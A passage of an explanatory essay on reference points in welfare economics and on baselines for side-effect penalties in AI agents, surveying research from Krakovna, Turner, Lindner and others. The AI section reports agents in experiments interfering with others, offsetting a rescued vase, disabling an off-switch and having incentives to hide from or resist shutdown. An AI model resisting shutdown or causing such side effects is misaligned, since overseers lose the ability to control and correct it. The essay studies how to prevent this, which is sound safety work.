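He first considers policies whose costs and benefits fall on the same people. He argues that whether they prefer such a policy cannot depend on which question the analyst asks. Nadia, whose utility is her wealth times the quality of her air, would refuse to pay 70 of her 100 for the clean-up. Now suppose she has already paid, leaving her with clean air and wealth of 30. She would accept 30 to have the dirty air back, and undoing the deal would return 70, so she would undo it. Both questions lead to the same decision. She would demand 100 to give up clean air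 only if she had got it without paying.

This works for Nadia because her preferences are consistent. A loss-averse person might refuse to buy the clean-up and also refuse to sell it back, so the starting point would still matter for that person. Hammitt's argument then depends on the view that a planner should disregard that inconsistency, which not everyone accepts.

When some people benefit and others are harmed, Hammitt would ask directly whether the benefits justify the harms. He warns against letting analysts "obscure this question through a technical debate about valuation measures". For the airport, the question is whether the benefit of quiet to Ann justifies the harm of noise to Bob, which can't be determined from either row of the table.

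Adding up gains and losses in money compares people by counting a pound equally whoever has it. Hendren (2020) points out that the Kaldor–Hicks test is mathematically the same as giving everyone's money a weight of one, so the economists who adopted it to avoid comparing people were still making a comparison. In terms of utility, that comparison favours the rich. Bressler and Heal (2022) show in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change* that an unweighted sum is equivalent to giving more weight to a person's utility the less an extra pound matters to them, which cancels out the greater benefit a poor person gets from the pound.

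The consequences can be hard to defend. In 1995 a draft chapter for the UN's climate panel valued deaths in rich countries at ten times deaths in poor ones. India's environment minister called this "absurd and discriminatory", and the panel dropped the approach during its review. Bressler and Heal see a case for such valuations when the same population pays and benefits, or when taxes compensate the losers. Neither condition holds for people in Niger who die because of American emissions. For climate policy they would instead weight each person's gains and losses by how much an extra unit of money matters to them.

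Hendren notes that compensating people through the tax system also changes how much they earn, so it costs a government more to provide an extra dollar to the poor than to the rich. When a policy benefits poor people directly, achieving the same gains through redistribution would be expensive, which is a reason to give those gains extra weight even on efficiency grounds.

### Scoring final outcomes instead

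Hammitt's question calls for an objective that compares people explicitly. The usual choice is a social welfare function, which scores final outcomes and needs no starting point. *Incorporating Social Welfare in Program-Evaluation and Treatment Choice* (2021) says these functions are widely used in public finance because adding up CVs and EVs is problematic. Analysts can also approximate one by weighting the gains and losses in an ordinary benefit-cost study, an approach that *Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights* contrasts with the Kaldor–Hicks view.

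To score the airport's options this way, suppose Ann has wealth of 120, Bob has 100, and each person's utility is their wealth with noise and twice their wealth with quiet. These assumptions reproduce all four of the prices Ann and Bob gave. State A then gives Ann 120 and Bob 200, and state B gives Ann 240 and Bob 100. B is better by the sum of utilities, 340 to 320, but A is better by the utility of whoever is worse off, 120 to 100. The planner still has to decide how to weigh Ann against Bob, but where the planes fly today no longer affects the answer.

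In practice nobody hands the planner a table of utilities. One solution is to use each person's money-metric utility, which values every state at the same reference prices. Equivalent income extends the idea to health, housing and other things without a price. Da Costa, Decancq and colleagues (2024), in *Preference elicitation methods and equivalent income*, define it as the income that, combined with a reference level of everything else that matters, would be exactly as good for a person as her actual situation. For someone with income $y$ and other circumstances $z$, and with $\bar z$ as the reference level, equivalent income is

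$$y^* = y - WTP(z \to \bar z)$$

If a woman earns £30,000 and would give up £10,000 of it to be in perfect health, her equivalent income with perfect health as the reference is £20,000.

A planner who uses this measure still has to choose $\bar z$. With Ann's and Bob's current preferences, the choice doesn't change any ranking, because their equivalent incomes equal the utilities above if the reference level is noise, and all four figures halve if it is quiet. But suppose instead that quiet is worth 80 to Bob however rich he is.

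| Reference level | Ann and Bob in state A | Total in A | Ann and Bob in state B | Total in B | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 120 and 180 | 300 | 240 and 100 | 340 | B |
| Quiet | 60 and 100 | 160 | 120 and 20 | 140 | A |

The decision now depends on the reference level, as it did for Nadia and Tom. Ann's gain from state B is 120 when the reference is noise and 60 when it is quiet, which are her original WTA and WTP, while Bob's loss is 80 in both cases. (Quiet gives the smaller figure here, although it gave the larger one as Ann's reference state, because the reference now fixes the circumstances and not the level of welfare to be matched.)

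This problem is milder than the original one. A planner who uses quiet as the reference point will rank A above B wherever the planes fly today, so the airport never gets contradictory advice or switches back and forth between the two. The choice of reference point may also have no effect on the decision. For example, a planner who cares only about the person with the lower equivalent income picks A in both rows.

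### What the reference level should be

Da Costa and colleagues describe the choice of reference level as an ethical matter that data cannot settle. They report that ethical arguments favour an ideal level and that most empirical studies use an ideal level, such as perfect health.

An ideal is an attractive reference because comparisons among people who already enjoy it then depend only on income, and tastes matter only for people who fall short of it. Suppose Ann and Bob both have wealth of 100 and live in quiet. If the reference is quiet, both have an equivalent income of 100. If the reference is noise, Ann's equivalent income is 200 and Bob's is 180, because Ann would need more compensation for noise. The planner would then treat Bob as worse off, although he and Ann have the same wealth and neither hears any noise.

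Some people will reject the consequences of using an ideal reference level. A man who earns £60,000 and would give up £45,000 of it to be free of an illness has an equivalent income of £15,000, below that of a healthy cleaner who earns £18,000. A planner who gives priority to the worst off would therefore help him first. This may well be right if his illness is severe, but it relies heavily on what he says he would pay, and Da Costa and colleagues warn that answers to hypothetical questions can differ from what people would actually do.

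People can have different ideal levels of the same thing. For example, one person would like to work 20 hours a week and another 45. Da Costa and colleagues consider it plausible to use each person's own ideal as the reference point here. This differs from using each person's own wage as the reference price, which produced contradictory rankings in the Belgian data, because two people with the same preferences have the same ideal but may earn different wages.

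Capéau and colleagues give two more reasons to use the same reference prices for everyone. With personal reference prices, an analyst can change who counts as better off by changing which good has its price set at one. Personal prices can also violate a principle for comparing people whose tastes differ. Suppose every situation that Ann finds at least as good as her own is one that Bob would prefer to his. Ann then seems clearly better off than Bob. A measure with common reference prices always ranks her higher, but one with personal prices may not.

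Other measures of individual welfare need reference levels too. Equivalent life-years replace income with length of life, so the analyst must set a reference quality of life. Health economists often set good health at 1 and death at 0, and people's scores are comparable only because everyone's scale shares those two points. In life-satisfaction surveys, people rate their own lives without a reference level set by the analyst. People adapt to their circumstances, as Da Costa and colleagues point out, so someone used to illness or noise may give a high score. A planner who relies on these scores includes each person's own reference point in the objective, along with any changes in it over time.

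## Whether losses should weigh more than gains

A planner who works from people's choices instead of their life-satisfaction scores can decide what to include, and the hardest decision is whether to include loss aversion. A welfare objective should count the extra harm from losses if they make people's lives worse by as much as their choices imply. But if people are wrong about how bad losses are, an objective based on their choices will include the same error.

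### A mistake or part of well-being

Psychologists have found evidence for both views, as Reck and Seibold report in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence* (2023). In 2006, Deborah Kermer and colleagues found that people expect a loss to hurt more than it does, so they try to avoid pain they would not have felt. In 2009, Peter Sokol-Hessner and colleagues found signs that the pain is real, and that people who manage their emotions become less loss averse. Both groups studied small bets, which are weak evidence about losing a job or a home. Feelings also may not settle whether losses should weigh more, because a man who wants to keep his family's farm may care about the farm itself, not just the grief of losing it.

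Economic theorists have taken both sides too. Kőszegi and Rabin, who proposed that expectations set people's reference points, treat gains and losses as part of well-being. In their model, a person picks the plan that is best for her, counting the gains and losses she will feel. Hammitt belongs on the other side, because his argument about WTP and WTA works only if the planner disregards loss aversion.

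In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion that, as Bernheim describes it, defines welfare directly by choice, without assuming hidden objectives behind it. Option A is better than option B if a person sometimes picks A when B is available and never picks B when A is available. But suppose a woman would keep a mug rather than sell it for £5, and would also keep her £5 rather than buy the same mug. If both choices count, the criterion doesn't rank the mug and the £5. To rank them, the planner has to decide which choice was a mistake and discard it. Economists have not agreed on how to resolve such conflicts. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* lists six competing approaches, from classing some choices as mistakes to asking people how happy they are.

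The decision can reverse which policy is best. *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2022) studies default options, such as the pension contribution an employee makes unless she asks for a different one. Many people stay with the default as though switching were a large burden. If the burden is real, the employer should choose a default that suits most people, so that few have to switch. If staying put is a mistake, the employer may do better with a default that almost nobody wants, because people will then make an active choice. Goldin and Reck conclude that finding the best default requires deciding which of these is true.

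### Reck and Seibold's model

In the published version of their work, Reck and Seibold (2026) show that reference points often don't raise the same problem.

They consider a person who divides her income between a good $x$, at price $p$, and everything else, $y$. She chooses the amounts that maximise

$$u(x) + y + v(x, r)$$

Her intrinsic utility, $u(x) + y$, comes from the goods themselves. The last term, $v$, depends on how $x$ compares with her reference point $r$. Under simple loss aversion, which is common in applied research, $v$ is zero when $x$ is at least $r$ and falls by a fixed $\Lambda$ for each unit that $x$ is below $r$.

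The planner measures her welfare as

$$u(x) + y + \pi\, v(x, r)$$

where $\pi$ is the planner's judgment about loss aversion. It is 1 if the gain-loss term is part of her well-being and 0 if it is a mistake. Her behaviour cannot reveal $\pi$, because she chooses in the same way whatever the planner thinks.

Suppose Priya rents a tennis court at £6 an hour. Playing $x$ hours a month is worth $10x - x^2/2$ pounds to her, and each hour she falls short of the number she regards as normal brings disappointment equivalent to losing £2. A little more play is worth $10 - x$ pounds per hour, so without the disappointment she would stop at 4 hours, where this equals the rental price. Below her normal number, more play is worth an extra £2 per hour, so she would continue up to 6 hours if her normal number were at least that high. She therefore plays 4 hours if her normal number is below 4, 6 hours if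 it is above 6, and exactly her normal number if it is in between.

| Normal hours ($r$) | Hours she plays | Disappointment | Welfare if loss aversion is a mistake | Welfare if it is part of well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

(The welfare figures subtract what she pays for the court and leave out her income, which is the same in every row.)

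When her normal number of hours falls from 5 to 4, she gives up an hour that cost £6 but was worth £5.50 to her. She was playing it only to avoid a disappointment that she would no longer feel. Her welfare rises from 7.5 to 8 whether or not disappointment counts. When her normal number falls from 8 to 7, she still plays 6 hours, but she is now one hour short instead of two. Her welfare rises from 2 to 4 if disappointment counts and stays at 6 if it doesn't.

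For a small change in the reference point, Reck and Seibold split the effect on welfare, $w$, into two parts:

$$\frac{dw}{dr} = \underbrace{\pi\, v_r}_{\text{direct effect}} \;\; \underbrace{-\,(1-\pi)\, v_x\, x_r}_{\text{behavioural effect}}$$

Here $v_r$ is the rate at which the gain-loss term changes as the reference point rises, $v_x$ is how much the term adds to her willingness to pay for a little more of the good, and $x_r$ is how much more she buys as the reference point rises. If the term counts ($\pi = 1$), only the direct effect remains, because she is already choosing what is best for her and a small change in her choice makes almost no difference. If the term is a mistake ($\pi = 0$), only the behavioural effect remains, because she has been buying the wrong amount and any correction helps.

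The formula applies when she buys more or less than the reference amount. When she buys exactly that amount, the effect is $u'(r) - p$ under both judgments. For Priya at 5 hours this is $5 - 6$, so lowering her normal number at first helps her by £1 per hour. This rate shrinks to zero as her normal number falls to 4, so the whole move is worth only 50p.

Reck and Seibold prove that the direct and behavioural effects never have opposite signs, under conditions that include each additional unit of loss hurting as much as the last. A planner can therefore know whether lowering a reference point will help without knowing whether loss aversion is a mistake, which affects only how much it will help.

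Price changes are different. Suppose Priya's normal number of hours is 8, and the council taxes court time at £2 an hour and returns the revenue to her as a fixed sum. She now plays 4 hours instead of 6. If loss aversion is a mistake, the tax corrects it, and her welfare rises from 6 to 8. If her disappointment counts towards her welfare, her welfare falls from 2 to 0, because she is now four hours short of her normal number instead of two.

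### Retirement in Germany

Reck and Seibold applied the model to administrative records of German workers, focusing on people born in 1946. The pension system's stated normal retirement age for these workers was 65. The number who stopped work in the month they turned 65 was about thirty times what a smooth pattern of retirement would imply.

Financial incentives do not explain the spike in retirements at 65. The pension grew by 6% for each year a person worked past 65, compared with 3.6% for each year just before it, so people had a financial reason not to retire at exactly 65. The researchers used other thresholds in the pension rules, where only the financial incentive changed, to estimate how strongly retirement responds to money. They attributed the rest of the spike to loss aversion. They estimated that working a month past the normal age feels as though it costs an extra 46% of a month's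 gross wage.

The good here is leisure. Raising the normal retirement age lowers the reference point because people then regard a shorter retirement as normal. Reck and Seibold simulated raising that age from 65 to 66 and compared this with raising the bonus for working past 65 from 6% to 10.44% a year, which acts like a higher price of leisure. Each reform delays retirement by four and a half months on average.

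| Effect per worker (euros) | Normal age raised to 66 | Bonus raised to 10.44% |
|---|---|---|
| Pension system's finances | +6,358 | −1,741 |
| Worker's lifetime consumption | +4,230 | +12,147 |
| Ordinary burden of extra work | −2,950 | −2,187 |
| **Total if loss aversion is a mistake** | **+7,638** | **+8,219** |
| Extra dislike of work past the normal age | −6,835 | −8,743 |
| Relief from the higher normal age | +7,946 | 0 |
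| **Total if it is part of well-being** | **+8,749** | **−523** |

Raising the normal retirement age from 65 to 66 improves total welfare whether loss aversion is a mistake or part of well-being. If it is a mistake, people have been retiring too early for their own good, and the reform partly corrects this. If it is part of well-being, people who work past 65 feel less of a loss when the normal age is 66. A larger bonus for delaying retirement also gets people to work longer, but it leaves the normal age at 65, so they feel every extra month as a loss. The best bonus is 20.4% a year if loss aversion is a mistake and 7.8% if it is part of well-being.

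Most of the gain from the higher normal retirement age goes to the pension system. Workers gain only €1,280 on average if loss aversion is a mistake, and €2,391 if it is part of well-being. These figures come from simulations rather than measurements of workers' well-being, so they depend on the model being right about why people retire at 65.

### The incentive to lower expectations

Under simple loss aversion, a lower reference point is always at least as good as a higher one. Priya does best when her normal number is 4 or lower. If other players would be happy with 2 or 3 hours, a planner who has to set one normal number for everybody can use the lowest of these. Nobody is worse off, and everyone plays the amount that suits them. By the same reasoning, the best policy for Germany would be to set the normal retirement age as high as possible.

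A planner whose objective counts disappointment can therefore raise her score without giving anyone anything, by persuading people to expect less. A hospital could warn patients of year-long waits so that a six-month wait came as a relief, and an employer could announce a pay cut and then leave wages unchanged.

Reck and Seibold don't recommend pushing reference points to extremes. In an early abstract, they wrote that lowering reference points generally improves welfare if other biases and side effects do not interfere. But the published abstract claims positive effects only for "local increases" in the normal retirement age, meaning increases from roughly its current level.

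One reason for the narrower claim is that people can be loss averse about more than one thing. Suppose Priya also budgets for the court hours she regards as normal, and each hour beyond that budget annoys her as much as losing another £1. If her normal number falls from 4 to 3, a fourth hour feels as though it costs £7, so she plays only 3. Her welfare falls from 8 to 7.5 under both judgments. The best reference point is now exactly 4, the number of hours she would choose if she had no feelings about gains and losses.

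German workers may have similar feelings about income. Someone who retires at 63 has less to live on than if she had worked until the normal age, and raising that age makes the shortfall larger. To estimate how common these feelings are, Reck and Seibold asked what share of the people who retired at exactly 65 would otherwise have retired earlier, and their preferred estimate is 13%. In the supplement to the published article, they report that raising the normal age to 66 then improves total welfare by €7,630 per worker if loss aversion is a mistake, but by only €2,713 if it is part of well-being. Workers themselves lose €56 on average in the first case and €4,973 in the second, but the pension system gains more than they lose. The best normal age is above 68 if loss aversion is a mistake and slightly below 66 if it is not.

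The 13% estimate depends on an assumption about when people would have retired if no age had seemed normal. According to the working paper, the reform would lower total welfare if the true share were above about 40% when the extra weight on losses is treated as a mistake, or 18% when it is treated as part of well-being. Because 18% is not far from 13%, the finding that the reform helps under both judgments is less secure than the first set of figures suggests.

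Another limit is that raising the normal retirement age usually also delays the age at which people can claim a full pension, which cuts their benefits. When Reck and Seibold included this cut in the version with loss aversion about leisure alone, total welfare rose by as much as before, because the cut only moves money from workers to the pension system. But the average worker was now worse off, by €2,379 or €1,268. The reform counts as an improvement only if a euro is worth as much in the pension system as it is to a worker.

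Workers may also not believe that 80 is a normal age to retire, and some may base their idea of normal on something else, such as the earliest age at which they can claim a pension. Changing the official age would then shift their reference points less, or not at all, and a researcher who cannot observe those reference points would not know who had gained.

### Objections to the result

The conclusion that a lower reference point is better depends on whether Priya really dislikes losses, which we cannot infer from her choices. Suppose instead that she does not dislike losses, but enjoys tennis more than she seemed to and undervalues any hour beyond her normal number. Playing $x$ hours is worth $12x - x^2/2$ to her, but when choosing, she undervalues each hour above normal by £2. She would then make exactly the same choices as before, at every price and with every reference point. But moving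 her normal number from 5 to 4 would lower her welfare from 17.5 to 16, because she was already playing too little.

Reck and Seibold call this pattern gain discounting and consider it less plausible than loss aversion because of psychological and neurological evidence about how people react to losses. That seems reasonable, but even the direction of the result then depends partly on evidence about mental processes, which the model was supposed to make less important.

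The result also changes if large losses stop hurting more as they grow. If Priya came to regard 50 hours a month as normal, she might stop caring about one hour more or less and play about 4 hours. A planner who considers loss aversion a mistake would then find an absurdly high reference point as good as a low one, while a planner who counts her disappointment would find it the worst possible choice.

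A cautious planner can look for a reference point that does well under both judgments. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, treat a planner's doubt about a person's true preferences much like a conflict between two people. If the planner thinks disappointment counts with probability $q$, Priya's expected welfare is $6 - 4q$ when her normal number is 8. When her normal number is 4, it is 8 for any $q$. Naik and Reck find that the best reference point is what the person would choose without gain-loss feelings, provided that she must be able to afford the reference point and that additional losses don't hurt less as losses grow. If the planner can lower expectations about each good separately, however, the lowest possible expectations are best again. They acknowledge that a planner who could set people's reference points so freely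 would have a "likely unrealistic amount of power".

Kőszegi and Rabin avoid the problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Under this assumption, the hospital cannot make patients expect a year's wait unless some of them do wait that long. This removes the incentive to deceive, but only because nobody in the model can be deceived. Real patients can be deceived, at least for a while, and an objective that counts only their disappointment includes no penalty for lying to them. The loss of trust might eventually lower their welfare, but a planner who looks only a year ahead would miss that.

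A moral objection applies even when nobody lies. Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting poverty may learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies, so their contentment is a poor measure of how well they live. Under simple loss aversion, the government that broke its promise of piped water could improve welfare by persuading the households still without it to stop hoping for it.

Some people would give losses extra weight, regardless of how losses feel, because they think it is worse to take something from a person than to fail to give her the same thing. A planner who holds this view needs a baseline that she cannot move, such as a treaty or a legal right. Otherwise she could avoid the charge of taking anything by first lowering people's expectations. But a fixed baseline leaves out some real distress, for example when a family loses a home that they had lived in for years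 but had no right to keep. She can count that distress as part of the family's utility, as long as she does not give herself credit for reducing it by teaching people to expect eviction.

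## Baselines in side-effect penalties for AI systems

Designers of AI agents faced the choice of baseline in the late 2010s, when they tried to stop agents from doing damage that nobody had told them to avoid. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximize a reward that the designer defines. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly will knock over a vase in its path. The designer can penalize breaking vases, but she cannot list everything the robot should leave alone.

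A side-effect penalty, or impact measure, replaces the list with a general rule: the agent loses reward for moving the world away from a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, b_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action, and $r$ is the reward for the task. $b$ is the baseline state, the deviation measure $d$ gives the distance from it, and $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty. With a suitable weight, the robot walks around the vase, because the detour reduces its reward only slightly. It still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for the eggs.

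### Three baselines

Write $I(s)$ for the state that follows $s$ if the agent does nothing for one step, and $I^t(s)$ for the state after $t$ such steps. If chance plays no part, the three usual baselines are

$$\text{starting state: } b_t = s_0 \qquad \text{inaction: } b_t = I^t(s_0) \qquad \text{stepwise inaction: } b_t = I(s_{t-1})$$

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues test it in a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent earns its reward for reaching a certain square, which takes equally long whether or not it touches the belt. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world cannot return to its starting state. The agent can prevent this by taking the dish off the belt. Researchers call this interference, meaning that the agent blocks a change that it did not cause and that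 nobody wanted it to stop.

The inaction baseline removes the reason to interfere. The customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing, so the agent isn't penalized when he does. But suppose a vase on the belt will fall off the end and break, and the agent is rewarded for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counts as a deviation and is penalized at every step. The agent does best by taking the vase off the belt, collecting the reward, and then putting the vase back on to break, which is called offsetting.

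*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to solve this problem by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent has no penalty to avoid.

However, a comparison one step ahead misses delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase. The usual remedy is a rollout, a simulation of what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. The penalty compares a rollout starting after the action with one starting after doing nothing, so it counts the broken vase as soon as the agent puts the vase on the belt.

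Even with rollouts, the penalty gives an agent no reason to prevent damage that its own earlier action set in motion. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase in the hall unless someone shuts the door. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that this penalty is the same whether or not the agent then shuts the door. If the penalty counts every change and not only harmful ones, shutting the door adds a further penalty, because it changes what would otherwise have happened to the vase.

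With the plain inaction baseline, the agent has a reason to shut the door, since the vase would have survived if the agent had stayed at home. But the same baseline made it put the rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues want a baseline that separates the two cases. Opening the door was only a means to the task, so the agent should undo its effects, whereas the rescued vase's survival was the purpose of the task. They suggest using a causal model to identify the effects of completing the task, and protecting only those from being undone. This works when the task has a clear end, but they leave open how to extend it to tasks that earn reward throughout.

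Another proposal, from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020), keeps the inaction baseline and rewards the agent for every moment the task stays done. The agent would then leave the rescued vase alone. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent receiving this steady reward has a reason to resist being switched off, and that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore real damage.

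*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) suggests a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at once and compares the whole plan with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would shut the door after opening it if both steps were part of one plan. It would have no reason to undo something it did years ago, and undoing it could do serious harm if people had since come to rely on it.

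### How to measure the distance

The simplest deviation measure is how hard it is for the agent to return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which counts how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let $R(x; y)$ be 1 if the agent is already in state $y$, less the longer it would take to get there from $x$, and 0 if it never could. Then

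$$d(s; b) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} \max\big(R(b; y) - R(s; y),\, 0\big)$$

where $S$ is the set of all states. Breaking a second vase rules out more states, so it adds to the penalty. In the undiscounted version, $R$ does not fall with the time a journey takes, and the agent pays only for what it can never undo.

Turner and colleagues count goals instead of states, in a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer picks a set of extra goals, which can be random. Let $Q_i(s, a)$ be how well the agent could do at goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty is

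$$\sum_i \big|\, Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \,\big|$$

which the method divides by a scaling factor. Random goals can work because some actions affect many goals at once. Spilt paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, probably including the one the designer forgot to mention. In their small test worlds, five random goals were enough.

Relative reachability is truncated, meaning that it counts only decreases, while attainable utility preservation also counts increases. Turner and colleagues included increases because a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage an agent from hiding when it expects its operators to switch it off. An agent that hides can pursue almost every goal better than it could when switched off, so hiding produces mostly increases.

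### The early experiments

Most of the early evidence comes from gridworlds, simple games on a board of squares. Krakovna and colleagues trained an agent in each of their worlds with every combination of baseline and deviation measure. They tried eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, and reported the one that worked best. On their scale, 1 is the behaviour the designer wants and 0 is the unsafe behaviour.

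In the sushi world, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0, because the agent took the customer's food. In the vase world, the agent without a penalty scored 0.98, and the ordinary form of relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored 0. A poor baseline was therefore worse than no penalty, and tuning the penalty's weight did not help. The undiscounted form of relative reachability avoided offsetting, because taking a vase off the belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty. The stepwise baseline worked in both worlds with every deviation measure.

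In a third test environment, the agent had to move a box, and the shortest route pushed the box permanently into a corner. The simple measure of whether the agent can return to the baseline failed with all three baselines because it ignores the size of the damage, which a good baseline cannot make up for.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds, changing one design choice at a time.

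| Penalty | Leaves the crate out of the corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off-switch working | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction, decreases only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

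The starting-state agent interfered with the pallet and the inaction agent put the vase back, as the theory predicts. Krakovna and colleagues found that starting-state penalties protected the off-switch. This is probably compatible with Turner's result, because Krakovna and colleagues tuned the penalty weight for each world, and Turner's starting-state agent also left the switch alone when the weight was high enough. The stepwise agent needed rollouts from an accurate model of the world to achieve its perfect record. A version that learned without a model and looked only one step ahead disabled the off-switch.

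These worlds are tiny, and their designers built them to expose particular faults. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) offers a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns, and the test measures how much it disturbs the others. Some boards contain spawners, which produce new yellow cells at random.

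Wainwright and Eckersley scored an agent by comparing the board with the range of boards that would have arisen without the agent. Training with this baseline would have required a full simulation, so they instead trained with a simple penalty for departing from the starting state. On static boards, the penalty helped a little. In the removal task, a penalty weight of 1 reduced disturbance from 0.27 to 0.19 of the possible maximum, but the share of the task completed also fell, from 0.76 to 0.70.

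On removal boards with spawners, the penalty made the agent much more destructive. Disturbance of the yellow patterns rose from 0.09 without a penalty, about what chance alone would produce, to 0.91 with a penalty weight of 0.5. The agent was destroying new cells to keep the board as it had been at the start. It also took 988 steps on average, up from 131.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tested attainable utility preservation on SafeLife with a single extra goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration. On boards with spawners, their agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent without a penalty, while an agent with a starting-state penalty usually earned nothing. The results on static boards were mixed. In an easy creation task, their agent caused 28% of the side effects of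 the agent without a penalty and earned more reward. On boards with more patterns to disturb, it caused 63% and earned less. In a removal task, it cut side effects by only a quarter, and the starting-state penalty did much better. That is to be expected, because a static board would have stayed in its starting state without the agent. They mostly tested agents on their training boards, so the results are weaker evidence of how an agent would behave somewhere new.

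### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe. Lindner and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent driving on a motorway, which would probably crash if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed a milder form of the problem on a winding road. If doing nothing would lead to a crash at every moment, an agent that spills coffee in the car receives no penalty, because the crash would have spilt it anyway.

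The stepwise baseline is especially likely to fail when doing nothing is unsafe, as in a moving car, because it compares each action with letting go of the wheel at that step. The plain inaction baseline can also fail, for example if the agent takes over from a human driver at full speed. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default for the car, such as following the road. Lindner and colleagues say an expert could write a safe default policy for a particular task, but that this can take a long time and is not always possible. They consider the general problem unsolved and think these penalties are not ready for tasks that need continuous control.

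Rollouts rely on the same assumption. When a rollout is used to evaluate a jump, the simulated agent takes off and then does nothing, so it never lands properly. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's planned next actions instead.

Another criticism is that these penalties treat large changes as bad ones. Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. If it found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage it from doing so. Adjusting the penalty's weight cannot fix this, because any weight high enough to prevent the poison would also shut the plant.

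In a chaotic environment, even an agent's movements can change the weather weeks later, so every action looks like a large deviation from the baseline. The problem is worse for agents that predict consequences better. A designer might start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, but the agent could go straight from doing nothing to doing harm, with no weight in between at which it acts safely.

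### What recent work has kept

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly kept doing nothing, or some other safe default, as the baseline, but has changed what it compares with that baseline. Several of these papers use the penalty as one part of a larger design. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses an extension of attainable utility preservation as one of five separate objectives and gives the limits on impact priority over the task.

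Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, kept the stepwise baseline and counted only decreases, but had to supplement this penalty. Their gridworlds follow a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In one, the vat stood on the agent's shortest route. Without a penalty, the agent smashed the vat to save time and freed the trapped person in 98.7% of runs. With the side-effect penalty, it walked around the vat and freed the person in only 0.3% of runs.

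Tong and colleagues then added a reward for improving the trapped person's situation, compared with doing nothing, and the rescue rate rose to 99.8%. In the simplest world with nobody trapped, the agent still left more than 99% of the vats intact. Unlike the penalty, the reward credits improvements. It estimates the person's situation by how well the agent could pursue random goals in the person's place, which is a rough guide to welfare. This estimate works here because being stuck in a vat is bad for almost any goal.

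Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the baseline of doing nothing with an action that the designer designates as safe, such as handing the decision to someone else. They also replaced the agent's ability to reach goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. The penalty is the total difference between the scores for the proposed action and those for the safe one. Its weight adjusts itself as the agent works:

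$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm observed at step $t$, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The weight rises after harm and falls otherwise, so the designer doesn't have to guess it in advance. In tests on software repair and on text games with moral choices, the rate of violations closely matched the target. The guarantee holds only if the designated action is safe, so the designer of a self-driving car still has to specify what the car should do by default.

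Others have dropped the idea of distance from the baseline altogether. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use the world without the agent as a threshold of value. An agent is beneficial if it does better than that world by the designer's own preferences, and detrimental if it does worse, however much or little it changes. To say how bad a result is, they add a second reference, the value $V^{\perp}$ of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want. With $V^{\varnothing}$ for the world without the agent, performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, if

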